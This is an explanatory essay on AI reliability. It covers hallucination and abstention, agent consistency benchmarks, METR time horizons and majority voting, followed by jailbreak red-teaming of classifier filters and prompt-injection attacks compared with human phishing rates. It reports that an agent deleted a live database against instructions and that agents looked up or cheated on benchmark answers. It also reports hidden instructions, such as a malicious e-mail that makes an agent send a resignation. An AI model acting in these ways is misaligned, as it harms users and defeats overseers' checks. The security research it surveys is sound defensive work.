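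A high hallucination rate can be sensible. If a model is 60 per cent sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and gives them all, it should get about 60 right and 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 100 per cent because it never declined to answer, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) would be about 20, compared with zero if it had declined every question. The right amount of guessing depends on how much harm an error does, so a rate of zero isn't necessarily the best target.

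Still, the range from 4 to 59 per cent is too wide to come from a statistical law that applies equally to all the models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Google's rate rose from 4 to 11 per cent between two models released four weeks apart. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the earlier model's high overall ranking to its lower rate of hallucination, so a developer can reduce guessing and still compete.

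That ranking, the Intelligence Index, now includes AA-Omniscience among its nine tests, which is close to the reform that Kalai and colleagues want. Scores on AA-Omniscience have improved since the test began. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in late 2025 only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44. But much of this improvement comes from models knowing more, and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic still guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer.

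### Whether people make things up more often

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters that AI models probably hallucinate less than people do, but "in more surprising ways". BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* quotes him as first saying that the comparison depends on how one measures hallucination. He was arguing that hallucination would not prevent AI from reaching human-level intelligence.

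Whether a model is more reliable than a person depends on how reliability is measured. One SimpleQA question asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president, and most people would say they do not know. Suppose a person answers five out of 100 such questions, gets four right and declines the other 95, while a model gets 65 right, gets 21 wrong and declines 14. The model has given 21 wrong answers to the person's one, but also about 16 times as many right answers. If both had to answer every question, the person would do far worse.

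Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Amodei also cited internal tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes. The result is easy to believe, and today's models know considerably more than those did. But a quiz score measures knowledge, not how often someone invents an answer, since a contestant who leaves a question blank loses the point without having made anything up.

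People also state falsehoods with confidence. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them give odds that their answers were right. Even when people put the odds at a million to one, they were wrong several times in 100. This is strong evidence that people are overconfident, but participants had to choose between two answers, so the study doesn't show how often they would have invented an answer to an open question.

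None of this evidence shows whether people or models hallucinate more. A fair test would ask both the same open questions, state the penalty for a wrong answer, and let both decline to answer. The people tested should also be the relevant ones. A hospital considering a chatbot for questions about medicines needs to know how often its pharmacists make up an answer when they could look it up, which a quiz for the general public wouldn't show.

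The second half of Amodei's claim has better support. People rarely give three different dates for one birthday after being told to answer only if they know it. When the *Nature* researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, Claude described a closed-end investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange and ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Both answers were wrong, but they contained detail that usually suggests a person has looked something up. People who are bluffing often hesitate or stay vague, which gives listeners some warning.

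### What a model gives up by declining

The hard limit is on what a model can know. More training on the same text won't reveal a birthday that the text doesn't contain. A web search can find many missing facts, but some birthdays aren't online, and some questions have no answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Unlike general proofs that no system can be perfect, the theorems of Kalai and his colleagues put a number on the limit. That number is a minimum rate of false statements only if the model has to stay calibrated.

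A model that may decline to answer has a different problem, distinguishing its knowledge from its guesses. The *Nature* study tested a simple check in which a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the answers, and declined if they disagreed. This catches random errors such as the three birthdays. The scores that Kalai and colleagues report imply these results per 100 questions, without and with the check.

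| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

With the check, GPT-5 lost seven right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones. The check is therefore worth using if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, which got more answers right to begin with, the harm would have to be at least half as large as the good. The check also requires running the model three times for each question, and users of GPT-5 or Grok 4 would get no answer almost half of the time. A developer who expects customers to leave for a chatbot that always answers has a reason to accept more errors.

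Some of this loss is avoidable. A model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can search for the answer instead of declining. *AA-Omniscience* suggests this use for models that know less but rarely guess. Stating the penalty for errors also helps, evidently because some of the guessing is a default that an instruction can change. When the researchers told the models that an error would lose them one point, Grok 4's average score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

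But instructions did not make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. An agent that has to decide whether its own work is finished can be similarly overconfident.

The check doesn't solve this either, because it misses errors that a model repeats. After the check, between nine and 20 answers per 100 were still wrong. If each wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right answer did good, as might happen with questions about drug doses, even Gemini 3 Pro's 61 right answers would not make up for its nine wrong ones. For the good to at least equal the harm, a model would have to be right on at least 90 per cent of the questions it answers. SimpleQA is deliberately hard and these models are a year old, so current systems would probably do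 better, especially with a search engine.

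## Agents that repeat the same office task

An agent that guesses wrong while handling a customer's request may refund the wrong order or cancel the wrong flight, whereas a chatbot that guesses wrong only gives its user a false statement. Offices get the same few requests all day, so a company that wants an agent to handle them needs to know whether an agent that gets a request right once will get it right again. An average success rate doesn't show that.

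*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in the period of about 24 months up to mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They also attempted 26 tasks from tau-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service and lets the agent change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

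Each agent tried each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed formats, such as how a database writes dates. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. A language model checked the records for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check.

The study divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task turn out the same way. Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when the wording, tools or formats change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks the rules of the task and how much harm results. The overall score leaves safety out because an average would hide the catastrophic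 damage done by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time.

If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

For a task solved four times in five, p is 0.8, 2p − 1 is 0.6, and the score is 0.36. Three successes in five give 0.04. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores one. Of two agents with 60 per cent accuracy, one might solve the same 60 tasks in 100 every time and score one, while the other has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task and scores 0.04. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second may approve one customer's refund and refuse an identical request from the next.

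### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose much more than reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the GAIA benchmark.

Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their confidence also came closer to their average success rate, but that doesn't always help a manager decide which cases to check. If an agent is right 70 per cent of the time and 70 per cent confident about everything, the manager can't tell which cases are more likely to be wrong. The most accurate agent on the tracker was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed only about 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per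 cent expected by chance.

Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions reduced their accuracy by between 4 and 24 per cent. The most accurate agent lost about 10 per cent, enough to bring 80 per cent accuracy down to 72. A clerk would treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as much the same request.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that consistency had hardly improved, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing a task. A correction to the study weakens this finding. The formula in the first version gave a consistency score of 0 to any task on which the five attempts did not all have the same result, so four successes in five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Scores in that version ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. With the corrected formula and newer models, they range from 0.55 to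 0.87, and the four most accurate agents have the four highest consistency scores.

Some of that advantage follows from how consistency is calculated. An agent with an average accuracy of 80 per cent must have a consistency of at least 0.36, and one with 95 per cent accuracy must have at least 0.81. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect. An agent would score 0.85 for consistency, which is typical of the best agents, if it succeeded four times in five on 23 per cent of its tasks and always got the same result on each of the others.

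The study used only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and did not test people. The researchers reduced the models' randomness where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. While revising the study, they found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file or on the web, and they closed these loopholes. The customer-service results come from 130 ordinary attempts per agent, far too few to distinguish 99.9 per cent reliability from 99.99 per cent.

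### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues, who created tau-bench in 2024, proposed a stricter measure, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. To estimate it, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

(number of ways to choose k from c) / (number of ways to choose k from n)

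They then average this over all the tasks. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, the result for two attempts is 28/45, or 62 per cent. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the result for eight attempts as 2.2 per cent and describes it as the chance that eight users in a row are served well. That figure is too low for a single task, because an agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would serve eight users in a row well about 17 per cent of the time. The formula works when averaged over many tasks.

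*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, from retail refunds to insurance claims. In one type of task, a bank employee asks for access to an internal application, and the agent has to check the employee's role and approvals before granting it. A program inspects the records afterwards and fails the agent for any wrong, missing or extra change. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

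| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Average success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate was only nine percentage points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it solved more than twice as many tasks in all 20 attempts. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5 per cent chance of success on every task, it would solve only about three tasks in 10,000 in all 20 attempts. It solved nearly half, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An office that identified those tasks could assign them to people and give the rest to the agent.

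Twenty successes in a row are weak evidence of high reliability, since an agent that fails one time in ten would achieve this 12 per cent of the time. Failures can also be hard to notice. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made a valid change to the records, so neither an error message nor the agent's reply would have revealed the problem.

### Time horizons and longer work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studies how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from the time a person needs. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way. Both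 horizons are measured by how long the task takes a person, and the agent is usually much faster.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures quoted by the forum user tdko. To cut failures from one in two to one in five, users therefore had to choose tasks less than a fifth as long. If the agent had failed at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 44 minutes. The actual horizon was shorter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Among tasks close to its 50 per cent horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

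Splitting a long job into 25-minute pieces reduces failures only if somebody checks each piece before the next one starts. Without those checks, five or six pieces, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, would all succeed only about 29 per cent of the time, which is worse than giving GPT-5 the whole job.

Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 per cent success gives a horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish such figures because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. METR (2026) cautions that even the 80 per cent horizon is not a fully separate measurement, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its ends independently. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that task difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time humans need goes from two minutes to 30, so a modest gain in ability can raise a model's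 horizon from three minutes to 30.

Newer models have become too capable for the existing tests to measure well. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure, and at over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It considered neither figure robust. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

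Horizons on everyday work appear to be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks gives leading models in September an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his figure for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. If both figures are right, raising the required success rate from roughly half to 80 per cent makes the tasks an agent can take on 10 to 20 times shorter, a steeper drop than GPT-5's on METR's tidier tasks. Naam himself lists the objection that some real requests may be impossible. If one in ten were, an agent would have to complete 89 per cent of the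 others to reach 80 per cent overall.

### How many nines unsupervised work needs

In *New Paper*, an essay about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents doing high-stakes work without supervision need three to five nines of reliability (99.9 to 99.999 per cent). Below that level, they think, it matters a great deal whether failures are predictable and how bad they are. They do not think agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

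The most accurate agent on the tracker fails 20 per cent of the time. Reaching three nines would mean cutting that to 0.1 per cent, a 200-fold reduction, which would take nearly four years if the failure rate halved every six months. The three researchers expect each further nine to be as hard as the last, so they reject the forecast they would get by extending their own reliability scores in a straight line, which is perfect agents in about three years.

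People who expect faster progress can point to METR's data. Newsroom America reports that the length of task leading models can complete has been doubling every four months, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. A 99 per cent horizon of half a minute that doubled every four months would pass an hour in a little over two years. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error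 in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

None of this shows that consistency has a structural limit. Some of the variation between runs comes from rounding and from how servers group requests, and engineers can work on both. Removing that variation would make an agent respond identically to identical requests, but customers would still word their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and rule-following improved because developers trained for them, and consistency might improve the same way. But nobody has yet measured an agent achieving 99.9 per cent reliability on realistic office work, so the disagreement is about how far to extrapolate. How much this matters for a particular office depends on whether something catches the errors.

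### Running the task three times

One way to catch errors is to repeat the task and take a majority vote. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and it does the task three times. All three runs are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2 per cent of the time. With nine runs, it would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

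If an agent with the same 90 per cent overall success rate always fails on the same eight tasks in 100 and makes only random slips on the other 92, voting raises its success rate only to 91.9 per cent. A company could instead let the agent act only when all three runs agree, and pass the other cases to a person. The table assumes that wrong runs all give the same wrong answer.

| Method | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
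|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% right | 90% right |
| Majority of three | 97.2% right | 91.9% right |
| Act only if all three agree | 73% of tasks handled, 0.14% of them wrongly | 94% of tasks handled, 8.5% of them wrongly |

Requiring agreement brings the agent close to 99.9 per cent reliability on the tasks it handles if errors are independent, but barely improves reliability if errors are shared. In that case, the high level of agreement could give the company false confidence.

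Real agents repeat many of their errors from run to run. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on one type of task, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. Voting can even lower the success rate when an agent is usually wrong. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 36 per cent chance of success on every office task that it didn't solve all 20 times, taking the majority answer from three runs would lower its overall success rate from 66.5 to about 63 per cent.

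Voting also has to happen before anything changes in the live system. Three runs on the live system could pay the same customer three refunds, so a company has to run the agent on copies of its records and apply only the winning change. A different kind of check, such as a simple program that blocks any refund larger than the original payment, works better for errors that every run shares.

### The Replit deletion and the supervision of new staff

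In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service writes software from users' descriptions, deleted a live database even though the user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing without permission. Rabanser and colleagues cite the incident as a case of an agent violating its instructions. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit began keeping the databases its agent uses for development separate from live ones.

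An average success rate would count the Replit agent's deletion of a database as one failed task, just like a misspelt heading. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that are each right 80 per cent of the time, but one sometimes puts documents in the wrong folder and the other sometimes deletes them permanently. Whatever made Replit's agent ignore its instructions, it could delete the database only because it had access to it. An instruction makes a deletion less likely, but withholding access or keeping a backup limits the damage even when the instruction fails.

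Companies already treat new employees this way. A new clerk usually can't delete the customer database, even if she interviewed well. A manager might let her issue small refunds, approve the larger ones personally, and review her cases for the first few weeks. METR compares the people in its tests to new hires or freelancers because they know little about the project beforehand, so its time horizons are also some reason to treat agents as newcomers.

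A manager deciding how much to relax checks cannot interpret an agent's record in the same way as a clerk's. A clerk who has handled 200 refunds well probably understands the policy and will cope with an oddly worded request, but the rewording results show that an agent may not. The clerk also remembers last week's correction, while an agent may repeat the error until somebody changes its instructions or software. But 200 good results from one copy of an agent are evidence about every copy, at least until the developer updates the model and the company has to test it again.

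An unreliable agent can be useful if someone checks its work. Suppose a request takes a clerk 30 minutes and checking an agent's draft takes five. If the agent is right 80 per cent of the time and the clerk redoes the rest, each request takes 11 minutes on average. The agent alone would get 200 requests in 1,000 wrong, and a clerk who misses one error in ten would reduce that to 20. Rabanser and colleagues think such supervision is why programmers adopted coding assistants so widely despite their errors, and they conclude that an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be a good assistant but unacceptable on its own.

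A company can make that decision separately for each kind of request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before testing and keeping the measures separate, so that a high success rate can't make up for broken rules. For some work, 99 per cent reliability may be enough. An agent that handles 100,000 changes of address a year at that rate makes 1,000 errors. Correcting them at €5 each would cost €5,000, while spending one minute checking each change would take a person almost 1,700 hours. A single deleted database could cost far more, so the company might let the agent change addresses without review but require a person to approve every deletion.

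## Systems trained to withstand hostile users and hostile text

An office agent that mishandles one refund in 100 does so by accident, but a fraudster can search for requests that confuse it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by the AI safety group Redwood Research to train a system that would follow a rule even when people did their best to make it fail. A language model had to continue a story by one sentence, and no character could be injured in that sentence, which anyone could check.

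One model, trained on fan fiction, proposed sentences. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above about 0.2 per cent, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. The filter discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters thought the remaining ones were about as good as unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many ways, so wrongly discarding a sentence matters little.

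The researchers then paid contractors to write passages that described an injury but the classifier scored as safe. In the first round, the contractors worked by hand. In the second, a language model reworded their successes into thousands of variants. In the third, the contractors used a software tool to speed up their search. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the passages that had fooled it.

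Among 100,033 ordinary passages, the final classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. That is about one in 1,200 injuries, or one in 37,000 of the sentences that the system would have accepted. (The 99.997 per cent that Vance quoted matches three misses in the 100,033 passages.) The classifier had also missed two before any of the attacks, so retraining made no measurable difference to ordinary use, but it did slow the attackers down. With the tool, contractors needed 26 minutes on average to find a passage that got through, up from 13, and without it they needed 44 minutes, up from 20.

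Redwood Research wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team later conceded that it "fell well short of that target" and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent, low enough to pass even the strict threshold.

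Somebody reading accepted sentences at random, at five seconds each, would need about 51 hours on average to find a failure, whereas somebody trying to cause one needed 40 minutes. An average failure rate weights each input by how often ordinary users send it, so an input that nobody would send by accident hardly affects the average, however badly the system handles it. An attacker who finds one input that causes a failure can keep using it, so the system's failure rate for that attacker may be close to 100 per cent.

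The experiment was not a good test of whether near-perfect behaviour is possible, because better training could have fixed much of what was wrong with it. The classifier was small even for 2022, and it had learned so little from the attacks that it still scored more than 99 per cent of a held-back set of them as probably harmless. Most contractors had written borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody died the day before, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team also suspected that some of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising its attackers' style.

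Redwood Research also pointed out that these were failures of competence, because a model that doesn't notice an injury can't avoid it. The team hoped that catastrophes that require skill, such as hacking into a data centre, would be easier to train away, since a model only has to refrain from them. That is plausible for a model's own misconduct, but less reassuring when an outsider tries to use the model's skills to cause harm.

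### Filters on a commercial chatbot

A chatbot can't discard a quarter of its harmless answers, because each user wants an answer to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, works within this constraint. It describes the first version of the filters that guard Claude against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. One classifier read the user's question and another read the answer as Claude wrote it. These filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its rules) from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%*.

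NeuronFeed reports that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant one approach that drew answers to all ten forbidden questions. An updated version refused few harmless questions but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

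Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to try to get answers to eight test questions past four versions of the successor system's filters. They counted a serious hole whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | Serious holes | Holes per million attempts | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Real traffic refused |
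|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Much of the final saving comes from using a probe as the first check. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores and refuses about one in 110 of those exchanges. A probe and a text classifier together caught more attacks than two text classifiers, because their errors overlapped less.

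The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Even at the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up only 3.7 serious holes on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some tests.

The number of holes per attempt is also very different from an ordinary failure rate. The single hole in the final version took about 30 hours to find, but anyone who knew about it could have used it repeatedly until Anthropic closed it. The paid attackers found no universal jailbreaks for the third version, but experts outside the reward programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. These filters make a successful attack take a lot of work, which will stop many people but perhaps not a well-funded group.

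Anthropic has accepted more wrongful refusals for its most capable models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, but a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent per exchange would affect only one session in 100 if each session had 20 exchanges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical jailbreak. But the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and expected to keep blocking some harmless requests.

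Better classifiers can reduce this problem but probably can't eliminate it. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type the same question, and a filter that receives only the question has to treat them alike. Anthropic therefore runs a separate check on who is asking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos.

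### Instructions hidden in web pages and e-mails

Agents can encounter hostile text even when their users are honest. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in his CV telling the agent to approve him. If the agent obeys, the applicant has taken control of it without having access to it. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection.

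The harm from a prompt injection attack depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses to such attacks in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one weakness the attacker found. In the demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a hostile e-mail in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

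Developers publish success rates for such attacks, but the rates are not comparable. In mid-2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported results for single and repeated attempts, OpenAI reported a single score, and Google reported no prompt injection results for Gemini. The figures below are for Anthropic's models, as reported by VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a later one. Gray Swan is a security firm.

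| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, general test | – | 2.0% after 15 |

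If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The measured rate for 100 attempts is much lower, at 63 per cent, so the model must resist nearly every attack in some situations and fail quickly in others.

The tests in the table differ too much to show an overall trend, but the last two rows are comparable. Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection as Opus 5's largest gain in its safety tests for agents. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in browsers about 31 per cent of the time before safeguards engaged. They failed against Opus 5 in all 129 test scenarios. This is a large improvement, but an agent with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all 129.

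Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every test of prompt injection. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Training a model to ignore hostile text evidently doesn't make it better at refusing malicious requests.

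GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77 per cent of those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent has to use outside content to do its job, which probably makes the hostile parts harder to ignore.

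Low success rates for a fixed list of attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. Against most of the defences, more than 90 per cent of the tailored attacks worked. A test with an attacker that adapts is more informative. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5 in a browser, and found that improved safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 8.0 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Even so, a developer's own attacker may miss weaknesses that a determined outsider would find.

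### Whether anyone can solve the problem completely

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to the scams that people fall for online. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new kind of attack, engineers retrain the agent to resist it. OpenAI wants users to trust the agent as they would trust a competent colleague who knows about security.

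In the same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which explains why the problem is so hard to fix by comparing it with an older weakness in databases. Attackers used to type commands into forms on websites, and the databases behind the forms would carry them out. Programmers largely solved this by keeping commands and data separate, so that a database never treats what a visitor types as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's e-mail as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions in the wrong place, but this only makes it less likely to follow them.

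David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks, and suggests that companies unable to tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without a language model. Some theorists have reached similar conclusions mathematically, under assumptions that others dispute.

This apparently structural limit restricts what can be guaranteed. It doesn't determine how low the failure rate can go, and Anthropic's results since then suggest that training could still reduce it a great deal. People have no such barrier either. A clerk who gets an e-mail forged in her boss's name reads the name and the request together, and has to judge whether to believe them.

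### How often people fall for phishing

Phishing e-mails are meant to trick people into clicking a link, giving away a password or sending money. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations to see who clicks. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* (William Gordon and colleagues, 2019) covers almost three million such e-mails from six American healthcare organisations. Staff clicked on 14.2 per cent of them.

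Training people to resist phishing seems to help very little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten imitation phishing e-mails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in California. They randomly assigned employees who clicked to different kinds of training or to none. The failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than among the others. Many employees closed the training page almost at once. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

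*Phishing in Organizations* (2022), by Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun, followed more than 14,000 employees at a large company for 15 months. Employees who were offered training after clicking on a phishing e-mail became more likely to fall for later ones, perhaps because the training made them feel protected. Gordon and colleagues did find fewer clicks at institutions that had already run many campaigns, but their study was observational, whereas the later studies assigned the training at random.

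The content of the e-mail affected how many people clicked far more than training did. In the Californian study, under 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, but about 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. People also perform much worse in their worst case than on average, and by the end of the eight months more than half of the staff had clicked at least once.

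On these figures, the best agents do better than people. Specialists who had 15 attempts at Opus 5 succeeded 2 per cent of the time, whereas ten mass-produced e-mails got more than half of a hospital's staff to click. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because somebody who clicks may still notice that the page is fake, while tests of agents generally count an attack only if the agent does what the attacker wanted. The study by Lain and colleagues allows a closer comparison, because it also recorded what employees did after clicking. About a third of employees clicked at least once, and about a quarter of all employees went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password. That is still many times the rate for Opus 5, even though the employees faced much less sophisticated attacks.

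### Practising on a copy

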